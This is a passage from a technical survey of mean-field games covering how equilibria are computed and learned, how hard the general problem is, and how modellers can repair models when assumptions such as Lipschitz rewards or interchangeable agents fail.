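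For comparison, being one cell closer to the bottom wall is worth about 2.7 per time step. Mirror descent with a step of 0.1 remained highly exploitable with the larger penalty. Repeated best response oscillated at high exploitability with the smaller penalty, whether or not it used a softmax. Random movement probably helps because it spreads the crowd, so the population changes less abruptly when the policy changes.

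Eich and colleagues combine averaging with regularisation in continuous time. In a left-right game at a temperature of 0.1, their plain loop oscillated while the averaged version converged. In a randomly generated game, the averaged version converged at temperatures down to 0.002 but failed at 0.001. They call this version fictitious play, but the printed algorithm gives the newest flow a constant weight, which makes it a damped loop. That may explain the failure, since any constant weight also stops working below some temperature in the beach example.

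### Weak monotonicity

Under weak monotonicity, the response may push the population neither towards equilibrium nor away from it. In a population version of rock-paper-scissors, each agent's reward is the share of agents it beats minus the share that beats it. The sum in the monotonicity condition is then always zero. If agents shift probability towards better actions each round, in proportion to the actions' rewards, the population spirals outwards from the even split. With a step of 0.1, its distance from the even split grows by about 1.5 per cent per round, or more than fourfold in 100 rounds, unless the population reaches the boundary first.

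Aydın and colleagues prevent the spiral with an anchor. Their method works directly with the state-action flow ρ. In round k it computes

ρ ← Proj[(1 − βₖ)ρ + βₖρ₀ + αₖR(ρ)].

The term αₖR(ρ) moves mass towards actions with higher rewards, and βₖρ₀ pulls the flow back towards the starting flow ρ₀. Proj then maps the result to the nearest flow that some policy can produce. The reward step αₖ shrinks like 1/√k and the pull βₖ like 1/k, so the pull becomes negligible relative to the reward step.

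They prove that ρ converges to an exact equilibrium, and to the one closest to ρ₀ if there are several. The error after k rounds is of order 1/√k, which they describe as the first explicit rate for unregularised discrete-time games that may have several equilibria. By their account, a 2025 method by Isobe and colleagues also converges to an exact equilibrium, but it has no known rate and requires solving difficult subproblems. They also report that a 2025 method by Dong and colleagues achieves the faster rate of 1/k for a regularised game.

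The guarantee has a large constant. In the smallest game in Aydın and colleagues' paper, with three states, two actions and two steps, the bound on the error after k rounds is about 300/√k, so guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes 900 million rounds. They also prove that the method converges no faster than 1/√k in this game, because the pull towards the start is still about 1/√k as strong as the reward step and keeps the flow away from equilibrium by a similar amount.

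Each round also takes a lot of computation. Finding the nearest possible flow is a quadratic optimisation problem, and the bound on the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of entries in the flow. The concert room has about 20,000 entries, so the bound is about 10¹³ operations per round. A round of mirror descent needs only one pass forwards through time and one backwards.

The Lipschitz condition on rewards is another obstacle. The concert room's logarithmic penalty satisfies it only because the program adds 10⁻²⁵ to each density, and the resulting Lipschitz constant is so large that the prescribed steps would be practically zero. The result is therefore valuable mainly as a proof that weakly monotone games are tractable. Mirror descent is the more natural first choice for computing an equilibrium in practice.

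### Equilibrium as an optimisation problem

Epidemics and traffic with delays fall outside this theory because their transitions depend on the population. For such games, Guo and Laurière express equilibrium as a minimisation problem called mean-field occupation measure optimisation, or MF-OMO, which requires neither contraction nor monotonicity. Its variables are a state-action flow ν, a value for each state and time, and a number z(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action at each time, which represents how much worse that action is than the best one. The objective is a sum of three errors:

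- the squared difference between ν and the flow that its own transitions produce;
- the squared error in the equations that relate values, rewards and z;
- the sum of ν(s, a) z(s, a), which is positive whenever agents use an inferior action.

The total is zero exactly when ν is an equilibrium flow. If the first two errors are zero and the values are optimal, the third error equals the exploitability. In the beach example with p = 0.5, half of the population uses an action that is worse by 0.5, so the third error is 0.25.

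Gradient descent can reduce the objective but may get stuck before it reaches an equilibrium. Suppose agents choose between two actions, a share p of them choose the first, and the first always has an advantage of 0.1 + 5(p − 0.3)² over the second. The only equilibrium is p = 1. But the objective has a local minimum near p = 0.3, because the advantage grows as p moves away from 0.3 in either direction. Descent can stop there, although an agent could still gain about 0.07 by always choosing the first action.

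Guo and Laurière's guarantee is local. If P and R are smooth enough and the starting flow is close enough to an equilibrium, gradient descent with a suitable step size drives exploitability to zero. The theorem does not provide a way to find such a starting flow, which is why Aydın and colleagues call the method intractable.

It has nevertheless done well in experiments. On the epidemic model with 50 steps, Guo and Laurière compared several versions of gradient descent on this objective with mirror descent, fictitious play and prior descent, giving each a similar running time. Only MF-OMO with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, reduced exploitability below 1 per cent of its initial value. With 100 steps, two other versions of MF-OMO also reached that level, but none of the competing methods did.

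The formulation can also be used to find several equilibria of the same game. Guo and Laurière tested it on a game with at least three, in which animals gather at one of several sites. When runs started within 0.05 of a chosen equilibrium, 65 to 75 per cent ended nearest to that one, compared with 25 to 45 per cent when they started within a distance of 1. In every setting, at least 95 per cent of runs reached some approximate equilibrium within 400 iterations. Running the program from many starting points is a practical way to look for other equilibria, but it cannot show that all of them have been found.

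If rewards are linear in the population and transitions do not depend on it, the modeller can find an equilibrium exactly by trying every possible set of actions in use. In the beach example, people use only the first beach, only the second, or both. If everyone uses the same beach, the other is better, so at equilibrium both must be in use. Their rewards are therefore equal, which gives p = 0.75. However, the number of cases grows exponentially. With two states, two actions and eleven steps, there are 3²², or about 31 billion.

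### How hard the general problem is

Yardim and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can solve all Lipschitz mean-field games unless one also exists for **PPAD** ("polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs"), a large class of problems that researchers believe to be hard. Its defining problem concerns a graph of separate lines and loops, in which a short program gives the neighbours of any node. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another endpoint. There must be one, because every line that starts also ends, but following the line may take exponentially many steps. With labels of 100 binary digits, the graph can have 10³⁰ nodes.

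A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. So every such game has an equilibrium, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time.

Yardim and colleagues establish PPAD-completeness for three mean-field problems:

- **Two-step games with Lipschitz rewards.** Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if transitions do not depend on the population. The permitted exploitability is a fixed constant divided by the number of states.
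- **Two-step games with linear rewards.** These are also PPAD-complete, but only when the required accuracy is part of the problem. The result therefore leaves open whether an efficient algorithm exists for a fixed, moderate accuracy.
- **The steady distribution of a fixed policy.** In a stationary game with Lipschitz transitions, it is PPAD-complete to find a distribution that approximately reproduces itself, even when nobody has to choose anything.

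The proof for linear rewards encodes a two-player game as a mean-field game. Half of the population starts as player 1 and the other half as player 2. At the first step, each agent moves to a state that represents one of its player's strategies. At the second, it receives the expected payoff of that strategy against the strategies chosen by the other half. This payoff is linear in the population distribution. An equilibrium of the mean-field game therefore gives an equilibrium of the two-player game. A small Lipschitz constant or a short horizon does not remove the difficulty of computing an equilibrium, but monotonicity does, because it restricts how the two players' payoffs can be related.

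For the steady distribution, the proof encodes a circuit in the population. Each state represents one component of the circuit, and the share of agents in that state represents the component's output. The transition probabilities add or compare these shares. A distribution is steady only if all the outputs are consistent, and finding consistent outputs is PPAD-complete when the circuit contains feedback.

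These are worst-case results, so a particular traffic or epidemic model may still be easy to solve. They are also consistent with the guarantees for strong regularisation, because a strongly regularised equilibrium may be far from an equilibrium of the original game.

Checking an answer is also much easier than finding one. In a finite-horizon game, computing a policy's exploitability takes only one forward and one backward pass through time. In a stationary game, the modeller can check a proposed policy and distribution together by applying Γ once and solving one Markov decision process. So even without a convergence guarantee, the modeller can reasonably run several algorithms from several starting points and keep the least exploitable result. There is little point in reducing its exploitability far below the error from having only N agents.

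## Learning an equilibrium from experience

The algorithms in the previous section need formulas for R and P. Without them, a modeller has to estimate rewards and transitions from data. How much control the learner has over the population that produces the data affects how quickly it learns and which equilibrium it finds.

### What the learner can access

Papers on learning mean-field games assume very different kinds of access:

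- **A simulator that accepts any population.** The learner names a state, an action and a distribution, and receives a sampled reward and next state.
- **Trajectories under chosen policies.** The learner can only tell agents how to behave. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, a central controller gives one policy to the whole population and possibly a different one to a single agent, whose trajectory it then observes.
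- **A single continuing run.** Nobody resets the population, and each agent sees only its own states, actions and rewards.

The first kind makes learning easy because the learner can hold the distribution fixed, solve an ordinary single-agent problem, and then update the distribution. But many simulators do not allow this, let alone real systems. The learner may also query distributions that no policy could produce, such as all the cars being on the far side of the city one minute after leaving home.

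Much of the theory, including the 2026 algorithm by Akbaş and colleagues, relies on such a simulator. In 2023, Yardim and colleagues compared five earlier algorithms for stationary games. All five let the learner manipulate the population, and only two could learn from a single path.

### How an error in the population spreads

A learner that cannot set the population collects its data at some distribution μ̂ when it wanted to know about μ. The Lipschitz conditions limit the damage. If the two distributions are a distance d apart, the expected rewards differ by at most L_R d and the transition probabilities by at most L_P d. In a discounted game with rewards between 0 and 1, the estimated value of a policy is then off by at most

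(L_R + γL_P / (2(1 − γ))) × d/(1 − γ).

The first term bounds the error from wrong rewards, and the second bounds the error from ending up in the wrong states. With L_R = L_P = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and d = 0.03, which is the typical sampling error for ten states and 10,000 agents, the bound is 0.165. This is small compared with the largest possible total reward, which is 10. If rewards jump at a threshold, data from just below it can't be used to estimate the rewards just above it, and no such bound exists.

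More data reduces the noise in individual rewards but does not remove a persistent gap between the population the learner observes and the one it is reasoning about.

### Policy mirror ascent

The algorithm in Yardim and colleagues' 2023 paper needs very little access. N agents learn in one continuing run, each from its own experience, after agreeing only on a schedule of K epochs. Each epoch goes as follows:

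1. Every agent keeps its policy fixed and resets its value estimates Q(s, a) to the largest possible value.
2. All agents play for a while without learning. This gives the population time to settle and makes each agent's current state nearly independent of its earlier ones.
3. Each agent learns from one recent transition. If it took action a in state s, received r, and then took a′ in s′, it moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + h(π(s)) + γQ(s′, a′). Here h is a bonus for random action, such as entropy.
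4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until their estimates are accurate enough.
5. All agents update their policies at the same moment. In each state, the new action probabilities u maximise

Σₐ u(a) q(s, a) + h(u) − ‖u − π(s)‖² / (2η),

where q is Q without the current step's bonus, and ‖·‖ is here the ordinary Euclidean distance. The last term keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a larger step size η allows a bigger change. The agents never compute a best response, which saves a lot of data.

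#### How much data it takes

In a centralised version, the algorithm learns from one agent's experience and gives every agent the same updated policy. After about 1/ε² time steps, the final policy is within ε of the equilibrium of the regularised game, plus an error of order 1/√N. The number of epochs and the waiting times add only logarithmic factors.

Yardim and colleagues report that two earlier methods need on the order of 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε^(4k) steps, where k is the number of actions. With ε = 0.1, two actions and hidden constants of 1, their own method needs 100 steps, while the earlier two need 10,000 and 100 million.

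Independent learners need more data because each agent sees different transitions and so updates its policy slightly differently. The value estimates are correct only if all agents follow the same policy, so differences between policies in one epoch cause errors in the next. The number of samples needed is of order 1/ε^(2+a), where a depends on the problem.

A simple calculation shows how the extra exponent a can arise. Suppose each epoch halves the distance to equilibrium but doubles any disagreement. Reaching ε takes about log₂(1/ε) epochs, during which an early disagreement grows by a factor of 1/ε. The early estimates must therefore be accurate to ε² instead of ε, which takes 1/ε⁴ samples instead of 1/ε², so a = 2. Yardim and colleagues prove that a is 0 if the game is smooth enough, but acknowledge that this condition may be too strong. They also suspect that the extra exponent may come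 from their proof and not from the problem.

#### The price in assumptions

The population update map Γ must be a contraction under every policy, which rules out models where robots can stop or epidemics can last. Every agent must also be able to reach every state from any starting configuration. A finite epidemic model violates this second condition as well, because nobody can catch the disease once it has died out.

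The algorithm also needs strong regularisation. Let L_q be the Lipschitz constant of the values q with respect to the policy that everyone follows, and let ρ measure how strongly the bonus h curves. For entropy, ρ is the temperature τ. Each epoch multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most

L_q/ρ + 1/(ηρ).

No step size can bring this below 1 unless ρ exceeds L_q. Collecting more data therefore does not remove the bias from regularisation.

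As with other contraction theorems, this condition can be far stricter than a particular game requires. In the one-day beach game from the previous section, L_q is 1/2, so the bound requires τ above 0.5 and, for τ = 0.6, a step size above 10. But if the agents know their values exactly, a step size of 1 takes them to the regularised equilibrium in a single update at any τ. The bound is too strict here because it counts every reaction to the crowd as a possible source of instability, while crowding in this game pushes agents back towards equilibrium.

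### Learning under monotonicity

*MF-OML* (Hu and Zhang, 2024) uses this stabilising effect instead of a contraction. N agents play M episodes of an H-step game, which restarts each episode. Rewards must be Lipschitz and monotone in the state-action distribution, and transitions must not depend on the population.

In round k, the algorithm derives a policy from its current state-action flow and runs k³ episodes. In each episode, one randomly selected agent explores by choosing actions uniformly at random, while the others follow the policy. The algorithm estimates rewards from the current round only, because rewards depend on the current population, but it estimates transitions from all rounds so far. It then shifts mass towards actions with higher rewards and moves to the nearest flow consistent with the estimated transitions.

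Hu and Zhang measure performance by **regret**, which here is the amount that an average agent could have gained by deviating, summed over all episodes. They prove two bounds:

- M^(3/4) + N^(−1/2) M under strong monotonicity, where the sum in the monotonicity condition is at most −λ times the squared difference between the two distributions, for some λ > 0;
- M^(11/12) + N^(−1/6) M under plain monotonicity.

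Dividing by M gives the regret per episode, which shows how much slower learning is in the second case:

| | Strong monotonicity | Plain monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Learning error per episode | M^(−1/4) | M^(−1/12) |
| Episodes needed to halve it | 16 times as many | 4,096 times as many |
| Population error per episode | N^(−1/2) | N^(−1/6) |
| Agents needed to halve it | 4 times as many | 64 times as many |

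If the hidden constants are 1, the two errors are equal in both cases when M = N². With 10,000 agents, they are equal at 100 million episodes, and more data beyond that help little.

#### Where the exponents come from

After k rounds the algorithm has seen about k⁴ episodes, so its transition estimates are off by about 1/k². The nearest flow under the estimated transitions may not be the nearest under the true ones. In the proof, an error of x in the transitions can cause an error of √x in the flow, so the flow can be off by about 1/k. This adds regret of about 1/k in each of the k³ episodes of round k, or about k² for the round. Over K rounds the total regret is about K³, or M^(3/4), because the total number of episodes, M, is about K⁴.

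If the game is only monotone, the algorithm adds an artificial congestion penalty of ην(s, a) to make it strongly monotone. The penalty biases the result by order η. Because the penalty is weak, each round corrects only a fraction of order η² of the existing error, so a learning error of M^(−1/4) can build up to M^(−1/4)/η². The bias and the accumulated error are of the same order when η = M^(−1/12), which gives the second bound.

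The same balance gives N^(−1/6) for the population error, but this exponent can probably be improved. Each update multiplies errors in the estimated rewards by the step size, which is of order η. Keeping this factor reduces the accumulated error from N^(−1/2)/η² to N^(−1/2)/η, which suggests a population error of N^(−1/4).

Aydın and colleagues' 2026 method for known models uses nearly the same update, but its pull towards a starting flow fades over time, so no bias remains. A natural next step would be to combine that fading pull with estimated rewards and transitions.

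#### Why the term in N does not average away

Even if the algorithm learned the mean-field equilibrium perfectly, an agent might still gain on the order of 1/√N by deviating in every episode.

Fluctuations also distort the reward estimates. Suppose each of 100 agents chooses between two places by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is −|p − 1/2|, where p is the fraction of agents at one of the places. In an infinite population, p is exactly 1/2 and the reward is 0. With 100 agents, the average reward is about −0.04, and running more episodes makes the estimate of this average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.

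As with a planner's costs, the size of this second error depends on the shape of the reward. If the reward were linear in p, the only remaining error would be of order 1/N, and it would arise because the explorer behaves differently from everyone else. The 100 agents really do receive −0.04, which counts as an error only because the proof compares it with the infinite population.

#### How large the constants are

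Hu and Zhang describe MF-OML as the first fully polynomial algorithm that provably finds Nash equilibria, up to the mean-field error, in games beyond variants of zero-sum and potential games. However, its guarantee can require an impractical number of episodes. In a game with ten states, four actions and a congestion penalty of ν(s, a), which is strongly monotone with λ = 1, the theorem guarantees only that each round reduces the distance to equilibrium by about 0.06 per cent, even with perfect estimates. A million episodes are enough for 44 rounds, over which the guaranteed reduction is less than 3 per cent of the initial distance. Guaranteeing that the distance halves takes about 1,100 rounds, or nearly 400 billion episodes.

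### Learning needs little data but may need much computation

The convergence guarantees for both algorithms require restrictions on the game. Huang, He and Krause (2024), in *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games is not Statistically Harder...*, ask how much data a learner needs to find an equilibrium without assuming contraction or monotonicity. They assume that rewards are known, that transitions and rewards are Lipschitz, and that the learner has a set of candidate models that includes the true one. The learner chooses one policy for the population and another for a single agent, as in the second kind of access above. The population is effectively infinite, so the analysis has no error term that depends on N.

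The method works by eliminating candidate models. The learner picks a reference policy π for the whole population. Each candidate predicts a population flow under π, and once that flow is fixed, the candidate is an ordinary single-agent model. The learner then finds the individual policy for which the remaining candidates' predictions differ most, observes one agent following it, and discards the candidates that fit the data poorly. It repeats this until all remaining candidates give the same predictions about what any single agent would experience when everybody else follows π.

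This is enough because whether π is an equilibrium depends only on what one agent can achieve while the others follow π. If two models agree on this, π is nearly an equilibrium in both or in neither, even if the models differ completely for other populations.

The learner chooses reference policies that eliminate at least half of the candidates each time. When no ordinary choice would do so, it constructs a special "bridge policy", which either turns out to be an approximate equilibrium or allows the data to rule out many candidates. A million candidates therefore take at most about 20 rounds, each no harder than a single-agent problem. For S states and A actions, the number of trajectories is at most of order

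H⁷ (1 + L_R H)² S A (log |M|)³ / ε²,

where |M| is the number of candidates and the total reward is at most 1. Unlike the 2023 bound by Huang and colleagues, it has no factor of (1 + L_P)^H.

#### The hidden cost in the number of candidates

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests if the modeller knows nothing about how transitions depend on the population, because the candidates must then cover every possible dependence. Lipschitz continuity makes a finite grid of distributions sufficient, since transitions cannot change much between neighbouring grid points. But even a coarse grid over ten states, with fractions in steps of 10 per cent, has 92,378 points, and each needs its own table of transition probabilities. log |M| can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states, as Huang, He and Krause acknowledge.

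It stays small if transitions depend on the population only through an average, such as mean speed, or follow a model with a moderate number of parameters. A modeller who can justify such a structure gains far more from it than from a better learning algorithm.

#### Control can need far more data

The same paper proves that mean-field control can require exponentially many samples, even in a finite model. Suppose that everyone receives the same reward, which is zero unless the population's distribution over states is close to one particular distribution. The planner has to find that distribution without knowing it in advance, and Lipschitz continuity doesn't help until the population is already close. In the game, no agent can change the distribution alone, so every policy is an equilibrium, even one that gives everyone zero reward. The game is easier to learn because the learner doesn't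 have to find a policy with a high reward.

#### Why this does not contradict the hardness results

The bound covers only the number of trajectories needed, not the computing time. Even when R and P are known and no data are needed, finding an equilibrium can be PPAD-complete. The elimination method has to compare all candidates under all possible policies and find equilibria of candidate models, which can take exponential time. The paper therefore also proposes a faster heuristic, which performed well on synthetic games with linear structure. In a general game, computing time will probably become the limiting factor before the amount of data does.

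### Agents that ignore one another

In many real populations, nobody coordinates the learning. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment and applies a single-agent method to whatever it observes. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, study what such agents learn when they observe one of the following:

- the state of every agent;
- their own state and the population distribution;
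- their own state and a summary of the distribution, such as "busy" or "quiet";
- their own state only.

Suppose all agents keep their policies fixed, try every action with positive probability, and estimate values by Q-learning. If the population can reach every joint state from every other, the estimates converge in all four cases. The limits are the true values if agents observe everyone's state, or if they observe the distribution and all the others use the same policy. Otherwise the limits are generally the values of a fictitious decision problem, in which the agent's observation is the whole state and everything the agent does not observe is averaged out.

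Suppose most taxi drivers move together between two districts, staying a long time in each. A driver earns 1 per step in the emptier district and 0 in the fuller one. One driver moves independently of the crowd and sees only which district the taxi is in. This driver learns that both districts yield 1/2 per step on average and sees no reason to move. A driver who could see the crowd would earn almost 1 per step. The first driver could infer where the crowd is from the last fare, but a policy that depends only on the current district cannot use that information.

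If the other agents' policies differ from one another, the current distribution may not contain all the information an agent needs. Suppose one agent always stays where it is and another always heads for place 2. A third agent who sees somebody at place 1 cannot tell which of the two it is, and so cannot tell whether place 1 is about to empty. Earlier observations would help.

#### Subjective equilibria

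Yongacoglu and colleagues call a set of policies a **subjective equilibrium** if each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to the values it has learned. The taxi driver's policy of staying put meets this condition, although the driver could gain nearly 1/2 per step with better information. A population that has stopped changing its behaviour may therefore be far from a Nash equilibrium, so its exploitability needs to be checked separately.

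Yongacoglu and colleagues also give an algorithm that leads independent learners to a subjective equilibrium. Agents hold their policies fixed while they estimate values. Agents that are satisfied with their policy, judging by their own estimates, then keep it, and the others try another. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove convergence when agents observe the distribution or every agent's state. When agents observe only a summary of the distribution, the proof requires an additional assumption, because a subjective equilibrium may not exist.

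Agents who observe the distribution can also aim for an exact equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents, the finite game has one in which every agent uses the same policy, based on its own state and the current distribution. The theorem requires no Lipschitz constant, because N agents can produce only finitely many distributions. For the same reason, it does not show whether that policy resembles the mean-field one.

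Yardim and colleagues' independent learners also see only their own states, yet they end up near a true equilibrium of the regularised game. Because Γ is a contraction, the distribution settles after each policy update and then barely moves, so an agent loses almost nothing by not seeing it. The taxi driver goes wrong because the distribution keeps changing. Before trusting independent learners, a modeller can record the distribution while policies are fixed and check whether its fluctuations shrink as N grows. If they do not, agents need to observe the distribution or estimate it by exchanging information with others.

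## Recognising violated assumptions and repairing the model

The guarantees so far assume that rewards and transitions change gradually with the population, that agents are alike and independent given the mean field, and that each agent has little influence on the population. When a real population violates one of these assumptions, the modeller can often change the model so that some guarantee applies again. Each change adds a new assumption, and some changes lose the 1/√N rate.

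### Where jumps come from

When rewards or transition probabilities jump, it is usually because a rule depends on whether the population has crossed a threshold. For example, a server crashes above a certain load, a meeting starts once a quorum has arrived, and a prize goes to the top tenth of the competitors.

A capacity limit does not always make the reward jump. Suppose a course has places for half of the population, and a place is worth 1. If a lottery decides who gets in, an applicant's expected reward is min(1, 0.5/p), where p is the fraction who apply. This reward is continuous in p, with an ℓ1 Lipschitz constant of only 1. The reward does jump if exceeding the limit spoils the outcome for everyone, as when a server crashes.

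### A game without an equilibrium

Suppose action A is to use a server, which pays 1 if at most half of the population chooses it and 0 otherwise, while action B always pays 1/2. Let p be the fraction of an infinite population that chooses A. If p ≤ 1/2, A pays more than B, so everyone should choose A. If p > 1/2, B pays more, so nobody should choose A. No value of p is consistent with the best response to it, so the game has no equilibrium.

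With an even number N of agents, putting N/2 on each action is an exact equilibrium. An agent who switches from A to B gets 1/2 instead of 1, and one who switches from B to A crashes the server with one user too many and gets 0. In the infinite model, one more user makes no difference, so every agent on B wants to switch to A.

The finite game also has an equilibrium in which everyone chooses by tossing a fair coin. An agent who chooses A succeeds if at most N/2 − 1 of the other N − 1 agents also choose it. Because N − 1 is odd, this happens with probability exactly 1/2, so A and B are equally good. The infinite model lacks this equilibrium too. As with the road that closes when more than half of the drivers choose it, the fraction choosing A in the model would be exactly 1/2, where A always yields 1.

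A symmetric game with finitely many players and actions always has an equilibrium in which all agents use the same policy. Such an equilibrium may not exist when agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as bids. *Mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium for a discontinuous symmetric N-player game* (2017) notes that some symmetric games with discontinuous payoffs have no symmetric equilibrium, although they may have asymmetric ones. A mean-field model with one common policy would not represent the asymmetric equilibria.

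One repair is to change the payoff only at the jump. As *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) recounts, the economists Leo Simon and William Zame proved in 1990 that a wide class of discontinuous games has an equilibrium if the payoffs at the jumps can be chosen along with the strategies. In the server game, setting A's reward to 1/2 at p = 1/2 makes the even split an equilibrium. That value is also A's average reward when N agents choose by tossing coins, so it has a meaning in the finite game. In other games, the modeller has to check whether the chosen payoff corresponds to anything real.

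### Smoothing and its cost

Most algorithms and error bounds need a finite Lipschitz constant, which a new payoff at a single point does not provide. The modeller can instead let A's reward fall linearly from 1 to 0 as p rises from 1/2 − ε to 1/2 + ε. The two actions then pay the same at p = 1/2, which is the only equilibrium. The reward changes by 1 while p changes by 2ε, or 4ε in ℓ1 distance, so

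L_R = 1/(4ε).

For ε = 0.01, L_R is 25. If N agents each choose by tossing a fair coin, the fraction who choose A has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which equals 0.01 at N = 2,500. The fraction therefore falls outside the band about a third of the time with 2,500 agents and about 5 per cent of the time with 10,000.

The smoothed reward also has to resemble the real one. Coin tossing is an equilibrium of the server game with or without smoothing, but only because the reward for B is exactly 1/2. If the reward for B is 0.7 instead and ε = 0.01, the smoothed model has its equilibrium at p = 0.496. The table shows what happens when N agents use this policy and the real server has a sharp limit.

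| Agents | Average reward from A | Gain from always choosing the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 4,300 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The policy is accurate for about 4,300 agents and less accurate for smaller or larger populations. With 100 agents, the fraction on A often exceeds the limit. With a million agents, it almost never does, so A is nearly always the better choice. If the jump is real and ε stays fixed, increasing the population eventually makes the approximation worse.

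#### When noise justifies the smoothing

A fixed band is correct if the limit itself is uncertain. Suppose the server's capacity varies from day to day, uniformly between 49 and 51 per cent of the population, and agents choose before they learn it. A's expected reward is then exactly the smoothed reward with ε = 0.01. This uncertainty does not shrink as the population grows, so L_R stays at 25. The gain from deviating is then at most about 2L_R/√N, or 50/√N, by the earlier bound for agents whose transitions do not depend on the population. For 250,000 agents, the gain is at most about 0.1.

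The agents' random choices also smooth the limit, but only over a width of about 0.5/√N. A modeller can account for this by replacing A's reward with the probability that at most half of N agents choose A. For 10,000 agents and a reward of 0.7 for B, this gives the correct equilibrium, p = 0.4974. However, L_R is now about 0.4√N, so the bound 2L_R/√N stays at about 0.8 for every N. The general theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing, and the modeller has to rely on the direct calculation.

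#### Targets that no finite population can hit

When the reward is discontinuous, cooperating agents may be unable to attain the reward the model predicts. *Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams* (2023) gives an example in which a team can bring a fraction of 1/√3, about 57.7 per cent, of an infinite population to one place. If only that exact fraction earns a reward, the infinite-population model predicts a reward that no finite team can earn, because 1/√3 is irrational. Rewarding any fraction close to the target solves this, but a narrow tolerance again means a large Lipschitz constant.

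### Quorums, ranks and auctions

If a meeting starts once 75 per cent of participants have arrived, its starting time is a **quantile** of the arrival times. A quantile varies smoothly with the population distribution only if people are spread out around it. If arrivals are uniform over ten minutes, the starting time for 100 participants has a standard deviation of about 26 seconds, which shrinks like 1/√N as the number of participants N grows. But if 74.9 per cent arrive on time and a bus brings the rest fifteen minutes later, the meeting starts fifteen minutes earlier when just 0.1 per cent of participants switch from the bus to arriving on time.

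Rewards by rank work the same way, since the cut-off for the top tenth is also a quantile. Independent randomness in each agent's result helps because it spreads the population out around the cut-off. Foguen Tchuendom, Firoozi and Breton (2025), in *Ranking Quantilized Mean-Field Games with an Application to Early-Stage Venture Investments*, study start-ups whose values fluctuate independently and of which an investor will fund only the best. They solve two versions of the model:

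- If each start-up aims to finish exactly at the cut-off, they find the equilibrium explicitly and prove that it is an approximate equilibrium for N firms.
- If each start-up only needs to reach the cut-off, they solve the model numerically. It remains open whether the equilibrium is unique and whether it is approximately right for N firms.

The second version is more natural. The two gave similar results in the scenarios tested, but the first changes the firms' objectives, so a modeller who uses it instead should compare the two again for other parameters.

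An auction with a single winner doesn't fit a mean-field model. Replacing the highest of 10,000 bidders changes the distribution of bids by at most 0.0002 in ℓ1 distance, but it changes who wins and perhaps the price. If 1,000 identical items are for sale, the model fits because the price depends on a quantile of the bids, which one bidder barely affects provided that the bids are spread out around it.

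### Jumps in transitions

A jump in transition probabilities is more harmful than a jump in rewards because it affects the next distribution. Gast and Gaujal (2010), in *Mean field Limit of Non-Smooth Systems and Differential Inclusions*, point out that most limit theorems assume the drift (the expected change in the population fractions) is Lipschitz, which restricts their use.

A **differential inclusion** removes this restriction by allowing several directions of change at the same point. *A birth-death model of ageing* (2018) defines the allowed directions at each distribution as all limits of the drift as nearby distributions approach it, together with all averages of these limits. Where the drift jumps, the population may therefore move in the direction from either side of the jump, or in any direction between the two.

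Suppose that at each step a random 1 per cent of the agents in the original server game reconsider and choose whichever action is currently better. When p is below 1/2, they choose A and p rises. When p is above 1/2, they choose B and p falls. The population approaches an even split and then stays within about half a percentage point of it. The differential inclusion predicts this, because the upward and downward directions at p = 1/2 average to zero. The prediction requires small steps, because if all agents reconsidered at once, p would alternate between 0 and 1.

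If agents prefer to join the majority, the population moves away from p = 1/2 on either side. A population that starts exactly there may move in either direction, and the inclusion has more than one solution. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) proves for a two-state model that the finite population converges to the inclusion's unique solution from all starting points except such points, but the theorem gives no rate. Chance similarly determines the outcome in the six-state counterexample described earlier, even though its transitions are Lipschitz.

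### When agents are not interchangeable

The remaining violations concern the agents themselves. For each, the table lists a sign that a modeller can look for in a simulator or in data, the usual repair, and what happens to the error for N agents.

| Violation | Sign | Repair | Error after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal agents | Agents in the same state get different rewards for the same action | Group agents into types, or average over their differences | 1/√N for finite models, plus an error that does not shrink with N |
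| Network | An agent's reward changes when the others trade places | A graphon game | Vanishes for almost all agents, no general rate |
| Powerful agent | One agent's action changes everyone's reward by an amount that does not shrink with N | A separate model of that agent | 1/√N if policies are Lipschitz |
| Shared shocks | Fractions vary between runs by an amount that does not shrink with N | A random mean field | 1/√N if policies are Lipschitz |
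| Different timing | Some agents have no action at a given step | Separate transitions for idle agents | 1/√N if the population update map is a contraction |

### Grouping unequal agents

If there are only a few types of agent, the modeller can include the type in the state, as described earlier. This does not work well if agents differ in a continuous characteristic such as their costs, because every agent may then be unique. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, instead divide the population into groups and treat everyone in a group as having the same rewards and transitions, for example those of an agent with the group's average costs. They bound the resulting average exploitability by the sum of two errors:

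- The **finite-population error** of a group with N_k agents is proportional to √(E/N_k), where E is the number of state-action pairs. If states and actions are continuous and have d ≥ 3 dimensions in total, it is proportional to N_k^(−1/d), which for d = 4 and 10,000 agents is 0.1 instead of 0.01.
- The **heterogeneity error** measures how far agents differ from the model of their group. For rewards it uses the root-mean-square difference, so a few unusual agents matter little. For transitions it uses the largest difference for any agent.

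In the main example, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on total production. A share s of the firms pays c₁ for raw material and the others pay c₂. Modelling all firms by one average firm causes a heterogeneity error proportional to √(s(1−s)) |c₁ − c₂|. Modelling them as two groups, one for each cost, removes this error but raises the bound on the finite-population error by a factor of up to √2. The two-group model therefore has the better bound when the number of firms N exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/(s(1−s)(c₁ − c₂)²). Halving the difference in costs quadruples this threshold.

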